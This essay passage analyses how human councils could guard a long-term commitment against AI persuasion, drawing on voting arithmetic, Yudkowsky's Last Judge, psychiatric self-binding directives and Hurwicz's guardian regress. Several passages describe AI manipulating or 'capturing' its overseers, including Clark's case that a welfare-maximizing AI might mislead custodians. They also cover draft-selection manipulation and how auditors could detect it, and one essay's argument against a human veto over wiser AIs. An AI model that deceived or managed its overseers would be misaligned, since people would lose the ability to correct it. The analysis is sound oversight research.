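A council could also shield some members and let the others consult AI. Suppose advised members approve 90% of justified releases, because they understand the case for them, but also 60% of unjustified ones, because AI can talk them into it. Shielded members approve 40% of justified releases and 10% of unjustified ones. If each group votes as a block and neither influences the other, the possible results are:

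| Advised members | Shielded members | Probability if the release is justified | Probability if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 36% | 6% |
| Yes | No | 54% | 54% |
| No | Yes | 4% | 4% |
| No | No | 6% | 36% |

In an invented example where justified and unjustified proposals are equally common, a yes from both groups raises the chance that the release is justified from 50% to about 86%, and a split leaves it at 50%. If advised members say yes and shielded members say no, the advised members may have understood something their colleagues missed, or AI may have fooled them.

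The council would need to know how easily AI can mislead its advised members before it could interpret a disagreement between them and the shielded group. A yes from the advised members and a no from the shielded group would count against the release if AI could talk advised members into 90% of unjustified releases, but in favour if it could talk them into only 20%.

A split between the two groups' votes can show that the advice affected them if the council assigned members to the groups by lot. Otherwise, the advised members might have already favored the proposal. Even with random assignment, a small council gives weak evidence. Suppose four of eight members are advised and four of the eight vote yes. If the advice makes no difference, at least three of the four yes votes will come from advised members 24% of the time.

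If both groups had to agree, the council would approve 6% of unjustified proposals for release, compared with 60% if the advised members decided alone. It would also reject 64% of justified ones. That figure would rise as the shielded members fell further behind, until their half of the council was in effect vetoing every proposal.

The groups should vote before they talk to each other, because an advised member who explains a vote to a shielded one passes on the AI's arguments. Experiments on AI panels also support voting first. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of one AI discuss a debate, members in the minority changed their answers about three times as often as those in the majority. Minority members who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong. Panels of different AI models showed the opposite pattern, though in the three-member panels this difference could be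 chance. In a separate experiment, people who discussed a debate with two AIs improved only from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could also be chance.

If the shielded and advised members disagree, the council could keep the commitment in force and ask the advised members to set out their case in writing, separating the claims that can be checked from the rest. The shielded members would record a second judgement after checking those claims, and a third after reading the whole argument. Each time, this would permanently reduce their shielding, so the council would need a steady supply of new shielded members. It might struggle to find any in a society where most people have consulted AI since childhood.

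## Telling a justified change of mind from a manipulated one

A council can compare its shielded and advised members to find out whether AI advice changes how people vote. But this comparison can't establish whether the change was an improvement, because good arguments and manipulation both change votes. Custodians therefore need a test for the conclusions of a long reflection, including conclusions that nobody held when the reflection began.

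### The Last Judge

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky faced this problem in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agree. In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in an obvious sense he wants box B. It is much harder to work out what Fred would want after decades of study, and today's Fred might not recognize the answer.

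Such a plan could work as designed and still produce something terrible. Yudkowsky therefore considered appointing a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and decide only whether to go ahead or stop.

He objected that this might give the past a veto over the future. Much about the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. Yudkowsky thought something about humanity's future was guaranteed to horrify people today, precisely because things would get better. A judge who stopped every horrifying future would stop the good ones along with the bad. He also admitted that if he wrote down ten moral dilemmas of the kind a Last Judge might face, he would not get all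 ten right.

He still kept the judge as a possible safeguard, because stopping a plan is a smaller power than directing it. Programmers who adjusted the outcome to suit themselves would be taking over the world, but if they only refused to go ahead, humanity would be no worse off than before. He would therefore forbid them to steer the outcome but allow them to stop it.

The distinction between blocking a plan and choosing one weakens when the judge can refuse repeatedly. Someone who rejects fifteen plans and accepts the sixteenth has in effect chosen one future out of sixteen. Yudkowsky would have allowed about three tries, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence (the base-2 logarithm of three). A council guarding a long reflection might refuse dozens of proposals over the centuries, and people drafting the next proposal would learn from each refusal what the council's members like. By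 then, its veto would give it much the same influence as choosing the plan itself.

A later post on LessWrong, *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, argues that the judge offers less protection than it seems to. It mainly discusses a version in which the judge is a prediction of what a person called Steve would think after long reflection. If the designers misunderstand what a human mind is, they may produce a mind that isn't really Steve's. In the post's example, this mind knows that it did not come from a human, feels uneasy about blocking anything humans have started, and approves a dreadful plan. The real Steve doesn't object either, because he doesn't understand what is wrong with the plan.

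A judge that does object may not help much. A team racing a dangerous rival could decide that repeated refusals must be a malfunction and disable the switch. Designers who rely on the judge may also examine their own plan less carefully, like a driver who thinks a seatbelt protects against every crash. The post accepts that a sensible driver is still better off with a seatbelt. It argues against treating the judge's approval as proof of safety, because approval is good evidence only if the judge would have objected to a bad outcome, and outsiders can't check that from a single bit.

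### Four possible tests

Custodians could give outsiders more to check by saying which test a conclusion had passed. Four tests are worth considering. "Starting values" are the values people held when the reflection began.

- **Result:** people with the starting values would accept the conclusion once somebody explained it.
- **Steps:** people with the starting values would accept each step that led to it.
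- **Robustness:** people reach the same conclusion when they hear the arguments in another order or from other advisers.
- **Fair discussion:** opinions move the way they do when ordinary people discuss the question on fair terms.

The visitor from 1800 would apply the result test. A reader of Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), a post on the same forum, suggests something similar. If almost everyone came to hold values that people in 2026 would hate, an all-consuming ideology would probably have taken over society, so humanity might commit itself now to the values of 2026. But the reader acknowledges that earlier civilizations with this idea would probably have locked in wives' obedience to their husbands.

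How badly the result test fails depends on what Yudkowsky called *distance*. The distance is short for box B, because Fred will agree as soon as he sees the diamond. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find the conclusion incomprehensible and couldn't tell wisdom from nonsense.

Yudkowsky's response was to treat warnings and instructions differently. If humanity's distant descendants would value cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody today can follow, that is a good reason not to destroy all the cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill one's life with them. He soon doubted whether this rule should be built into the AI from the start. But it suits custodians well, because by following it they would refuse irreversible steps they can't understand and keep options open even when they can't see their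 value.

The steps test can count more moral progress as legitimate. Some people in 1800 who would have rejected interracial marriage might have agreed that it was fair to listen to former slaves, or to check claims about race against evidence. If they would have accepted every such way of learning, the view they ended up with could be legitimate even if it shocked them. Similarly, Fred only has to agree that looking inside the boxes is a fair way to settle the matter, even if he dislikes box B.

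But a manipulator can also use respectable steps, by choosing which true stories people hear. Another example from the discussion of Dai's post shows how approving a type of step can go wrong. Someone trying to factor a very long number accepts a hint from a stranger, and it turns out to be correct. The stranger then offers more information, written on a pocket watch, and uses the watch to hypnotize the person into believing that the factors are 2 × 2. A custodian who had approved "accepting information from this source" would have approved the hypnosis.

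It also matters who accepts the process. People who have been through it may approve of it because it changed them, and successful indoctrination usually leaves people grateful for it. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* imagines a mind called Dave, who approves of any procedure that turns someone into Dave. If designers require the result of a procedure to approve of the procedure, they favour minds like Dave. Dave could even end up speaking for Steve, because every sensible version of Steve would object to a rule that favours Daves and so fail the requirement. Schelling similarly doubted whether Captain Ahab's later thanks would prove anything.

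Robustness is easier to test by experiment. The reader who proposed the values of 2026 points out that everything people learn frames what they learn later, so somebody who starts with world history may end up disagreeing vehemently with somebody who starts with Eastern philosophy. A council could test for this by convening several separate panels, each with a different adviser and a different order of arguments.

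Suppose a panel accepts a sound conclusion 80% of the time and an unsound one 40% of the time, and the council initially gives the conclusion a 50% chance of being sound. If four panels judge independently and all accept it, that chance rises to about 94%. But if one shared adviser determines all four verdicts, they count as a single verdict and raise the chance only to 67%.

Disagreement between panels is harder to interpret because it doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Another reader of Dai's post argues that people have no settled values about very unfamiliar situations and construct them as they go, in which case several answers may be equally legitimate. The first reader partly agrees, saying that a good process should reject slavery and cults but that it may not matter exactly how libertarian its conclusions are. Yudkowsky wanted his AI to leave options open wherever people's future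 wishes were unpredictable, and a council could do the same by postponing an irreversible step whenever its panels disagreed.

### What fair discussion does to opinions

The fair-discussion test has the most data behind it. Hewitt and colleagues, whose benchmark for good and bad AI influence came up in connection with shielding, take their standard from *deliberative polls*. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issue in small groups with people who may disagree, let them question competing experts, and then survey them again. People who disagree about a policy may still agree that this is a fair way to change one's mind.

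The researchers used four American polls, with 2,460 participants in total, to select 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, energy, voting and chatbot design. They asked 4,088 other Americans to talk to one of six AI models. About three quarters discussed one of the policy topics, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel.

About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Across the proposals, opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, both on the political questions and on the questions about chatbots. People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern. So the AI's effect on opinion came from discussing the issue, and it broadly resembled the effect of a fair discussion.

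The original polls on political questions had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas talking to AI did not narrow it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AI may tell people what they want to hear more than a political opponent would, but they did not test this explanation.

A match with the polls is also limited evidence that a change of mind was justified. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, a plain account of the same project, acknowledge that an AI could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They recommend treating a mismatch as a warning and using the comparison alongside other tests. The models in the experiment were ordinary discussion partners with no instructions to manipulate anyone, so nobody yet knows whether a manipulative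 AI would fail the comparison. One that knew the poll results could steer people toward them on 64 proposals and mislead people only on the 65th.

Custodians would find the comparison harder to use than researchers did. Polls go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed within a few years. In a society that had relied on AI advisers for generations, those advisers would already have influenced the citizens in any new poll. The test could also count against a conclusion that was right but took longer to understand than a citizens' discussion allows. Hewitt and colleagues accept that AI might sometimes inform people better than a poll does, and so move their views in the opposite direction from the poll.

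The six models affected opinions in very similar ways, even though participants rated DeepSeek's model as accurate and enjoyable and rated GPT-5 lower. Kroner Dale and colleagues find this similarity encouraging, but it raises a concern for the robustness test. Panels advised by six models that all push people the same way may be little better than panels that share one adviser.

### How psychiatry chooses between two wishes

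Doctors already have to decide which of a person's conflicting wishes to respect. In a *self-binding directive*, a patient who is well asks clinicians to treat them during a future episode of illness even if they refuse at the time. Schelling cited an early proposal of this kind. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, compared three jurisdictions:

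| Jurisdiction | Can a patient bind their later self? |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes. An independent physician must confirm that the patient can make the decision, and the directive must state when treatment starts, how long it may last and when it must stop. |
| Germany | No. Advance directives are binding, but patients can't set their own conditions for involuntary treatment. |
| England and Wales | Not directly. A patient can ask in advance for an assessment, but two doctors and a specialist social worker must agree to the admission. |

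*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people on the mailing list of a British charity. Of 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77% thought a self-binding directive was a good idea, 13% were neutral and 10% were against it. Of the 565 people whose reasons could be analysed, 463 supported the idea, and 89% of those supporters said that illness distorted their thinking or decisions. One wrote that when ill they become convinced that their suicidal plans are their true desires. They said they would be mortified if anyone overruled the care plans they had made in advance.

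Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 26 thought their wishes during an episode were valid. One described being happy and productive while manic, and feared a psychiatrist would press them to agree in advance to treatment they didn't want. Another said that even a mad person has the right to make bad decisions. The United Nations committee on disability rights goes further, rejecting the idea of impaired decision-making capacity and calling for an end to involuntary treatment.

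The survey shows that many people want this kind of custodian, but the 77% is a rough figure. Only about 5.6% of the mailing list completed the questionnaire or a parallel one for carers, and the question began with the statement that some people think the idea is good. Most respondents were probably well when they answered, so the survey mainly recorded how people view their ill selves when they are well.

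Clinicians usually settle such cases by asking whether the patient has *mental capacity*, the ability to make a treatment decision based on their own fundamental values. Capacity can be hardest to judge when the first warning signs appear, which is when a directive would help most. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* objects that such contracts usually take effect while the patient is most likely still legally competent. Ethicists also worry that the past self may have no authority over the present one. Scholten and colleagues found that patients and professionals rarely raised this concern and worried more about practical problems, such as outdated directives and relatives influencing what the patient writes.

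*Defining Autonomy in Psychiatry* offers a more direct test, which counts a motive as authentic if the person would endorse it on reflection. The paper adds that ambivalent people can still act authentically. The test often works for bipolar disorder because patients recover and can reflect while well. Many have also had several episodes and can compare being ill with being well. A civilization that reflects only once has no earlier episodes to learn from, and if its reflection may itself be compromised, the test can't show whether it was.

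Two other medical cases help distinguish a change of mind from a mere change of behaviour. *New VSED Advance Directive* discusses people who ask in advance not to be fed if they reach late-stage dementia. It argues that a patient who later reaches for food has neither revoked the directive, which would require understanding what it is, nor changed their mind, which would require a new attitude or belief about living with advanced dementia. *Consent in flux* considers people who agree to have a brain implant removed later but want to keep it after living with it. It argues that if they are still competent, their present wish deserves substantial weight because experience has informed it.

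A council could borrow from both. Before accepting that the public had changed its mind about a commitment, the council could ask whether people still understood what the commitment was for, and what they had learned that made it unnecessary. These questions would help identify cases where people had merely grown tired of waiting. They would be less effective against manipulation, since people who have been misled can often explain their new opinion well.

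### Trust in an AI and capture of a veto

Custodians may also use their veto less and less, and *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) distinguishes a good reason for this from a bad one. The good reason is earned trust, where people who can stop an AI watch it closely, see that it behaves well and decide to leave it alone. But the AI may instead have degraded their information, options or ability to coordinate, which Clark calls capture. This use of the word is broader than control through appointments, rewards and threats because it also covers manipulation. In both cases the custodians keep their formal power and don't use it.

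Custodians who hold back trust the AI if they would still hold back with an accurate view of its conduct. The AI has captured them if it gains by making their view inaccurate and does so.

An AI with good intentions could still capture its overseers. Suppose an AI wants to maximize the total welfare of eight billion people, and nine custodians sometimes block it for poor reasons, such as fear of blame. Misleading them reduces the welfare of at most nine people, while the AI expects everyone to benefit. Clark argues that such an AI may have an incentive to manage its overseers unless its goal gives weight to everybody's interest in having overseers who are free to object. Clark's argument depends on the AI being so certain about its goal and its own competence that it expects no useful correction from humans. Clark accepts that people dispute how common such AIs will be.

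Clark draws a harsher conclusion about custodians who can no longer evaluate what the AI does. Clark argues that they can't make an informed choice to leave it alone, so any decline in their use of the veto counts as capture, even if the AI has been perfectly honest. A Last Judge who returned a 1 without understanding the future on display would not be giving informed consent.

This is stricter than what we ask of patients, who consent to operations they could never assess. Patients can rely on records of how earlier patients fared, but nobody has such a record for new moral conclusions. A council could still consent to the parts of a proposal it had been able to check. It should also be able to answer "we do not understand this", which a one-bit judge would have to record as a yes or a no.

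### Are humans fit to judge yet?

Dai thinks that humanity is already in roughly this position. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he argues that people are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy and don't realize it, that they compete for status more than they admit, and that flattery, hero worship and plausible-sounding arguments easily mislead them. Neither more time to think nor AI that sincerely helps people think will necessarily fix these flaws. He would replace the long reflection with a "long self-correction", which might fail. His main reason for hope is that humans have somehow made progress on these flaws over a very long time, and could make more if nobody gained the power to derail the process permanently.

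Ord replied that he strongly agreed, and that he saw correcting human flaws as part of the long reflection rather than an alternative to it. He pointed out that philosophy, politics, religion and civil society had brought dramatic moral improvement over the past three thousand years, often when very few people were free to think about such things. He expects humanity to succeed if it removes the traps it could get stuck in and allows enough time, ideally thousands of years. He was not fully convinced by Dai, and wasn't sure what "humans are bad at philosophy" would mean precisely.

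Ord and Dai still disagree about what has to come first. Ord would reduce the risk of catastrophe before settling into reflection. He expects most later traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice them. Dai doubts that humanity can be secure until the correction is largely finished, because flawed people could lock in a wrong answer or end the process early out of shared overconfidence.

For custodians, this is a disagreement about how to treat an announcement that humanity is ready. On Dai's view, an early announcement is more likely to reflect overconfidence than a discovery, and the custodians probably share that overconfidence. Ord's view leaves them more room to approve, and he noted that the reflection would delay only radical steps such as building superintelligence or settling the galaxy. But he was also wary that formal structures could themselves become traps, a concern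 that applies to a council with a veto.

History gives Ord some support, since people abolished slavery without a council to certify their reasoning. But this evidence is weaker than it appears, because people judge past progress by the values they hold now, and a society whose values had drifted badly would also see its history as progress. Abolition also happened before AI could tailor an argument to each listener.

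### Can a defender recognize manipulation?

Christiano and Dai have argued about this last problem at length. Christiano imagines that people's own AIs will screen incoming messages. If an attacker can predict that a message will lead someone into a mistake, an equally capable defender should be able to predict this too, and explain the error or block the message.

Dai asked how this would work against an attacker who told an AI to befriend Christiano, discuss philosophy with him normally for many years and gradually convert him to some ideology. The AI's argument might contain an error that neither Christiano nor his own AI could find, because nobody knows which kinds of philosophical reasoning reliably lead to the truth. A filter could instead flag people who changed their minds in unexpected ways, but then anyone with a new moral idea might keep quiet to avoid being blocked, and moral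 progress would depend more on which changes of mind the filters allowed than on what people thought.

Christiano considered a simple version of the attack, in which the AI drafts several natural remarks and sends the one that pushes hardest towards the conclusion it favours. Hackenburg and colleagues' experimental system worked much like this. A defender can tell which way each remark pushes, and Christiano expected it to notice eventually that too many push the same way.

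Suppose, for example, that half of all honest remarks on a question support a conclusion. A manipulator writes three drafts of each remark and sends a supportive one if there is one, so 87.5% of the remarks it sends are supportive. The chance that at least nine of ten remarks support the conclusion is about 1% for an honest speaker and about 64% for the manipulator, so the defender can soon tell them apart.

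But if the conclusion is true, 87.5% of honest remarks might support it, and an honest speaker would then produce the same pattern as the manipulator. To recognize manipulation, the defender must already know how strongly honest arguments favour the conclusion, which is what the reflection was supposed to find out. Christiano saw this gap, which arises because the defender never sees the rejected drafts. He thought it could matter only when the right answer depends on things other people know and the defender doesn't, or when people want to defer to a process that involves others. A long reflection would probably meet both conditions much of the time.

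Christiano's argument is stronger than Dai's for threats and checkable falsehoods, but weaker for moral philosophy. Christiano compared defending people against manipulation to computer security. He thought this defense might be too hard for civilization to cope with, although it did not seem especially hard in principle.

A council could make manipulation by its own advisers easier to detect by requiring them to save every draft and letting auditors compare the sent drafts with the rejected ones. If an adviser kept replacing sound objections with weaker but more persuasive points, the auditors would have evidence that they couldn't get from the finished messages alone. They would have no such evidence against an AI that chose its words without writing drafts, or against an outsider who had spent years befriending a custodian.

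## Who guards the guardians

Auditors who check an AI adviser's drafts are custodians too, and somebody could bribe, replace or fool them. In a satire about husbands who post guards over their wives, the Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards. About five centuries earlier, Plato had been more trusting. In the *Republic*, Socrates tells his companion Glaucon that the guardians of an ideal city must never get drunk, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

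Hurwicz (2007) compared the two views in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, his Nobel lecture in economics. He had helped found mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested people to a chosen result. Such rules are useless if nobody enforces them, so he needed an answer to Juvenal's question.

### The rules and the moves people can really make

Hurwicz's argument has four steps, which apply to a council of custodians as follows:

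1. The designers of the council write its rules, which list the legal moves and their results. Members may vote yes, no or abstain, and seven yes votes out of nine release the commitment.
2. People can also make illegal moves. A member can sell a vote, a clerk can miscount, and a government can take the forbidden step without asking. Hurwicz called the game that includes these moves the "true game".
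3. The rules hold only if legal moves pay better than illegal ones in the true game, so somebody has to punish cheating.
4. The officials who punish cheating are players too. They can ignore an offence in return for a share of the proceeds, so they need officials above them, who need others in turn.

Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, illustrated the second step with chess. Either player could grab the other's king, but players don't because cheating would damage their reputation in the larger game of life. That penalty is not part of the rules of chess.

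Hurwicz used the distinction to correct a common claim that a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, enforces itself. He replied that economists who say this count only the legal moves, and that a player who cannot gain from another legal move may still gain from an illegal one.

Myerson first considered a strict test of enforcement, under which obeying the rules must be each person's best choice whatever everyone else does. But a normally honest person may have no reason to stay honest when everybody else cheats. He therefore proposed a weaker test, under which obeying must be the best choice for anyone who expects everyone else to obey. Many different sets of rules can pass this test in the same society. A council could also pass it while its members trust one another, then stop working when they lose that trust, even if its rules stay the same.

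### Ending the regress

Hurwicz observed that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available", so enforcement would be impossible if the chain of guards never ended. He thought it could end in several ways. Some devices need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. Some people won't cheat even when they would gain from it, and a few of them have enough power or prestige to restrain others. Hurwicz called these few "intervenors" and thought that they existed but were rare. In effect, Glaucon had assumed that all guardians were intervenors.

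Self-interest can also end the chain. Hurwicz described an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Senior judicial officials set up a sting and prosecuted them, probably because the arrests would advance their own careers. Where supervisors hold elected office, voters can dismiss them for tolerating corruption. The same voters live under laws that the lowest officials enforce, so the chain forms a circle. Hurwicz offered these examples as casual observation, and they show that the regress can end but not how often it does.

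Another remedy is to pay guardians well. Myerson explains that to deter an abuse, an official's job must be worth at least the gain from the abuse divided by the chance of discovery. If an abuse would bring in $1 million and has a 10% chance of being discovered, the job must be worth at least $10 million to the official. But people would pay to get such a job, so whoever controls appointments is then tempted to convict honest officials and sell their posts again.

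Myerson's solution is to make the leader depend on a group whose members can see how the leader treats each of them. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models a ruler who needs captains to win battles but would rather not pay them afterwards. Suppose there are ten captains. If they never talk to one another, a ruler who cheats one captain loses only that one. If they meet at court, the other nine will notice, and all ten may desert before the next battle. The ruler gains from this threat, because captains who expect fair treatment are easier to recruit.

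A ruler may even choose to become easier to overthrow. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) models a ruler whose investors fear that their capital will be seized. The ruler can reassure them by letting people organize against a seizure. In a numerical example, nobody invests under an absolute ruler, and the ruler does best by accepting about a 50% chance of losing power after any attempt to seize capital. Investors then bring in 52.4 units, and the ruler's expected wealth rises by about a quarter, even though false scandals will sometimes bring down a ruler who has seized nothing.

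But if the country has about twice the natural resources, the ruler prefers to keep absolute power and do without investors. Very capable AI could similarly weaken the checks on a government or company that owned it. An owner that no longer needed soldiers, workers or investors would have less reason to accept anyone's power to punish it.

Myerson's courtiers also have a narrow interest. They only make the ruler keep promises to them, and they could do this perfectly while helping the ruler rob everyone else. Custodians who defend one another's seats will preserve the council, but keeping the commitment still requires somebody who cares about it.

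### Four structures

Custodians could answer to a higher body, to one another, to the public or only to their consciences.

| Structure | How it stops the regress | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Higher guardian | One body has the last word | Nobody checks that body |
| Ring | Every body has another watching it | The bodies may collude or owe their seats to the same person |
| Public as last resort | Large numbers of people can resist or dismiss officials | They must recognize a breach and act together |
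| Character | Some guardians refuse to cheat even when it pays | Selectors can choose badly, and honest people can be wrong |

A higher guardian is worth having if it is harder to capture than the body below, as when the Caribbean Court of Justice restored Guyana's term limit. But an interested party then knows which body to capture. Choosing custodians for their character helps against bribes but much less against targeted persuasion, because an honest custodian who believes a false argument will vote for a false release.

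### A ring of three bodies

In Hurwicz's example of a ring, guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. In a similar ring for a long reflection, an audit office could watch the council, a court could watch the audit office, and the council could watch the court. Suppose each body has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, and a corrupt council wants to hide a false release.

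If the court checks only whether the audit office has filed its reports, the council needs only the audit office's help. The chance that both are corrupt is 0.05², or 0.25%. If the court also reads the council's files, all three must be corrupt, and the chance falls to 0.0125%. As Myerson saw, a court would have to read those files because part of the audit office's job is to watch the council, and nobody can judge the audit office without knowing what the council did. He concluded that guardians in a ring need some form of collective judgement, in which all of them hear the evidence against any one of them.

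Suppose one president appoints all three bodies, and there is a 2% chance that the president wants the release and fills every seat with loyal people. The chance of a hidden false release rises to about 2.0%, 160 times what it was. A fourth body appointed by the same president would hardly change this, because the president is a common cause of failure for all of them. If three unconnected appointers each had a 2% chance of wanting the release, the chance of a hidden false release would be only about 0.03%. Promotion can also connect the bodies, since a judge who hopes for a seat on the council has a reason to treat it leniently.

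The ring also depends on the watchers' powers. If the council can dismiss judges, two corrupt bodies are again enough to defeat the ring, because a corrupt council and audit office can remove an honest court before it exposes them. El Salvador's legislature similarly removed its constitutional judges before they could stop the president. If watchers can only publish what they find, no two of them can silence the third, but somebody outside the ring has to act on its findings.

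### When can the public enforce a limit?

Popular resistance stopped most of the failed attempts to evade presidential term limits, so the public can be an effective last resort. The political scientist Barry Weingast explained in a 1997 model why it often isn't. In the model, a ruler breaks a limit at the expense of one of two groups of citizens, and each group decides whether to challenge the ruler. The challenge succeeds only if both groups join it, because the ruler can stay in power with the support of either.

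Suppose the breach costs A 3 units, a challenge costs each group that joins it 1 unit, and a successful challenge reverses the breach. The losses are:

| | B challenges | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A challenges** | A loses 1, B loses 1 | A loses 4, B loses 0 |
| **A does nothing** | A loses 3, B loses 1 | A loses 3, B loses 0 |

If this happened only once, B would do nothing, because B would lose 1 unit by helping and gain nothing. A would expect this and submit. The ruler could ensure that B stays out by sharing some of the proceeds with B. But if the ruler might turn on B next year, B has a reason to give up 1 unit to help A now, because if B stands by, A may not defend B next year, and B could lose 3 units.

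This mutual defence works only if both groups agree on what counts as a breach. A should challenge only if the chance that B will join is above one in three. Suppose A needs four other groups instead of one, and each has an independent 70% chance of seeing the ruler's act as a breach. The chance that all four do is about 24%, so A should submit, even though most people probably agree with A.

A written constitution helps by giving everyone the same limits to watch. In Myerson's similar account of constitutional rules, anyone could write different ones, but the shared expectation that others would treat this as treason stops them. A fixed presidential term sets an especially clear limit because everyone can tell when it ends.

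Officials face a similar coordination problem. Dragu and Polborn (2021) modelled administrators whose ruler orders them to violate rights. Administrators who fear being punished once the ruler falls may stall, and the ruler may then prefer a legal policy that they will carry out properly. But each administrator's best choice depends on what the others do, so the same legal limit can hold in one government and fail in another.

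The public could defend a long reflection against some breaches much better than others. If a government took an irreversible step without the council's consent, everyone could see it. A false release by a captured or deceived council would look lawful, and people would disagree about whether it was a breach. The founders could make some warning signs, such as dismissing a member without a hearing or cutting short the waiting period after a vote, easier to recognize by listing them in advance. But a council that had simply made a mistake would show none of these signs.

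### A court or a president?

In 1931, the legal theorists Carl Schmitt and Hans Kelsen disagreed about who should decide whether a constitution has been broken. Schmitt argued in *The Guardian of the Constitution* that Germany's president should. Kelsen, who had helped draft Austria's 1920 constitution and had sat on the country's constitutional court, replied that a court should.

Schmitt argued that judges have authority when they apply a clear rule to established facts. In a serious constitutional dispute, the sides disagree about what the rule means, so whoever settles it is partly making the constitution. Judges who did this would be making political decisions without answering to voters, and political parties would fight to control the courts. Courts also act slowly, usually after the damage is done. Schmitt thought Germany's parliament was too divided among parties and interest groups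 to protect the constitution. He favored the president, who had a seven-year term, a mandate from the whole electorate and emergency powers, and could act at once.

Kelsen answered that all judging involves discretion. Judges interpret vague words in ordinary contracts and statutes too, so judges and legislators differ in degree. If a constitution is too vague for a court to apply, its drafters should make it more precise. He had warned in 1928 against letting courts strike down laws for violating words as vague as "justice". His best argument was that nobody should judge their own case. A president with emergency powers is among the people most likely to break the constitution, while a court has few powers to abuse.

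Events soon discredited Schmitt's choice of guardian. In July 1932 President Paul von Hindenburg signed a decree that let the national government take over Prussia, Germany's largest state, and Schmitt helped defend the takeover in court. In February 1933 Hindenburg signed a decree suspending basic civil liberties. Schmitt joined the Nazi party that spring. But Kelsen's court fared no better. Kelsen lost his seat in 1930 because a reform ended its members' terms, and the Austrian government disabled the court by emergency decree in 1933.

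Kelsen had the stronger argument about presidents, and his rule against judging one's own case applies equally to a government or company that wants permission for an irreversible step. Schmitt's objection is harder to answer for a long reflection, because no clear rule determines whether humanity has reflected enough. A court could still decide narrower questions, such as whether the council heard both sides and whether an interested party had paid a member. The council would still make the moral judgement, and no court could say whether it was right.

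### Guardians that do not drift

Some writers hope that AI could be a more reliable guardian than any of these bodies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They mostly leave aside whether anyone should build them.

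The argument starts with storage. A written text can't answer questions its writers never considered, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a new technology. An AI that had discussed hundreds of difficult cases with the founders could answer such questions, and engineers could store its whole mind.

Copies protect the stored mind from damage. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of an error, a majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of nine is wrong about once in 80 million cases. The arithmetic is the same as for a council with independent members. If all nine copies were in one building, a meteor that hit it would destroy them all, so the institution would have to keep them far apart.

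A perfectly stored mind could still change as it learned. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

- Before an important decision, start a fresh copy that has had no chance to drift.
- Brief several copies in different ways and have them discuss the answer.
- Regularly reset the AIs that do routine work.
- Let AIs with different experience vote, so that random changes cancel out.

Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. The argument assumes that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic power and uses loyal AI to keep rivals from building dangerous weapons or a competing institution. Hurwicz's punishers would then never ask for a bribe, because the founders would have built them to share the institution's goals.

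Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and survival solid but are less sure that people can give AI the intended values and keep those values from drifting. They put the chance that a society lasting a trillion years is feasible at 20% or more. Even so, each fresh copy of an AI custodian, unlike a human successor, would start with the founders' values instead of inheriting its predecessors' drift.

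Such a guardian would preserve the founders' mistakes equally well. Every copy would share any misunderstanding the designers had built in. A guardian built in 1800 might still be enforcing its founders' views on marriage. A cautious institution could even forbid any reasoning that might change its values, which Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge would halt progress in philosophy. They see more promise in an institution that resists all change except from a few sources its founders endorsed, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

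This would suit a long reflection better, since the AI would protect the procedure for release and leave the conclusion open. But it would still have to tell a real vote from a rigged one, and reflection from manipulation. An AI that never drifts would keep making those judgements by the standards it started with.

### Handing over the decisions

Bentham's Bulldog would avoid frozen values by choosing AIs that keep revising theirs. The essay compares a human veto over such AIs to a beginner's veto over the moves of chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The veto would make Carlsen play worse, and it would also make an AI much wiser than its overseers do worse. Bentham's Bulldog answers the objection that a handover can't be undone by arguing that keeping power in human hands carries a similar risk, because humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods.

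The chess comparison is less helpful than it looks, because we know Carlsen is better than a beginner from his wins, and moral judgement has no comparable record. A council's veto would also cover only irreversible steps, while the beginner can spoil any move. If the council wrongly refused a step, the AI could propose it again later.

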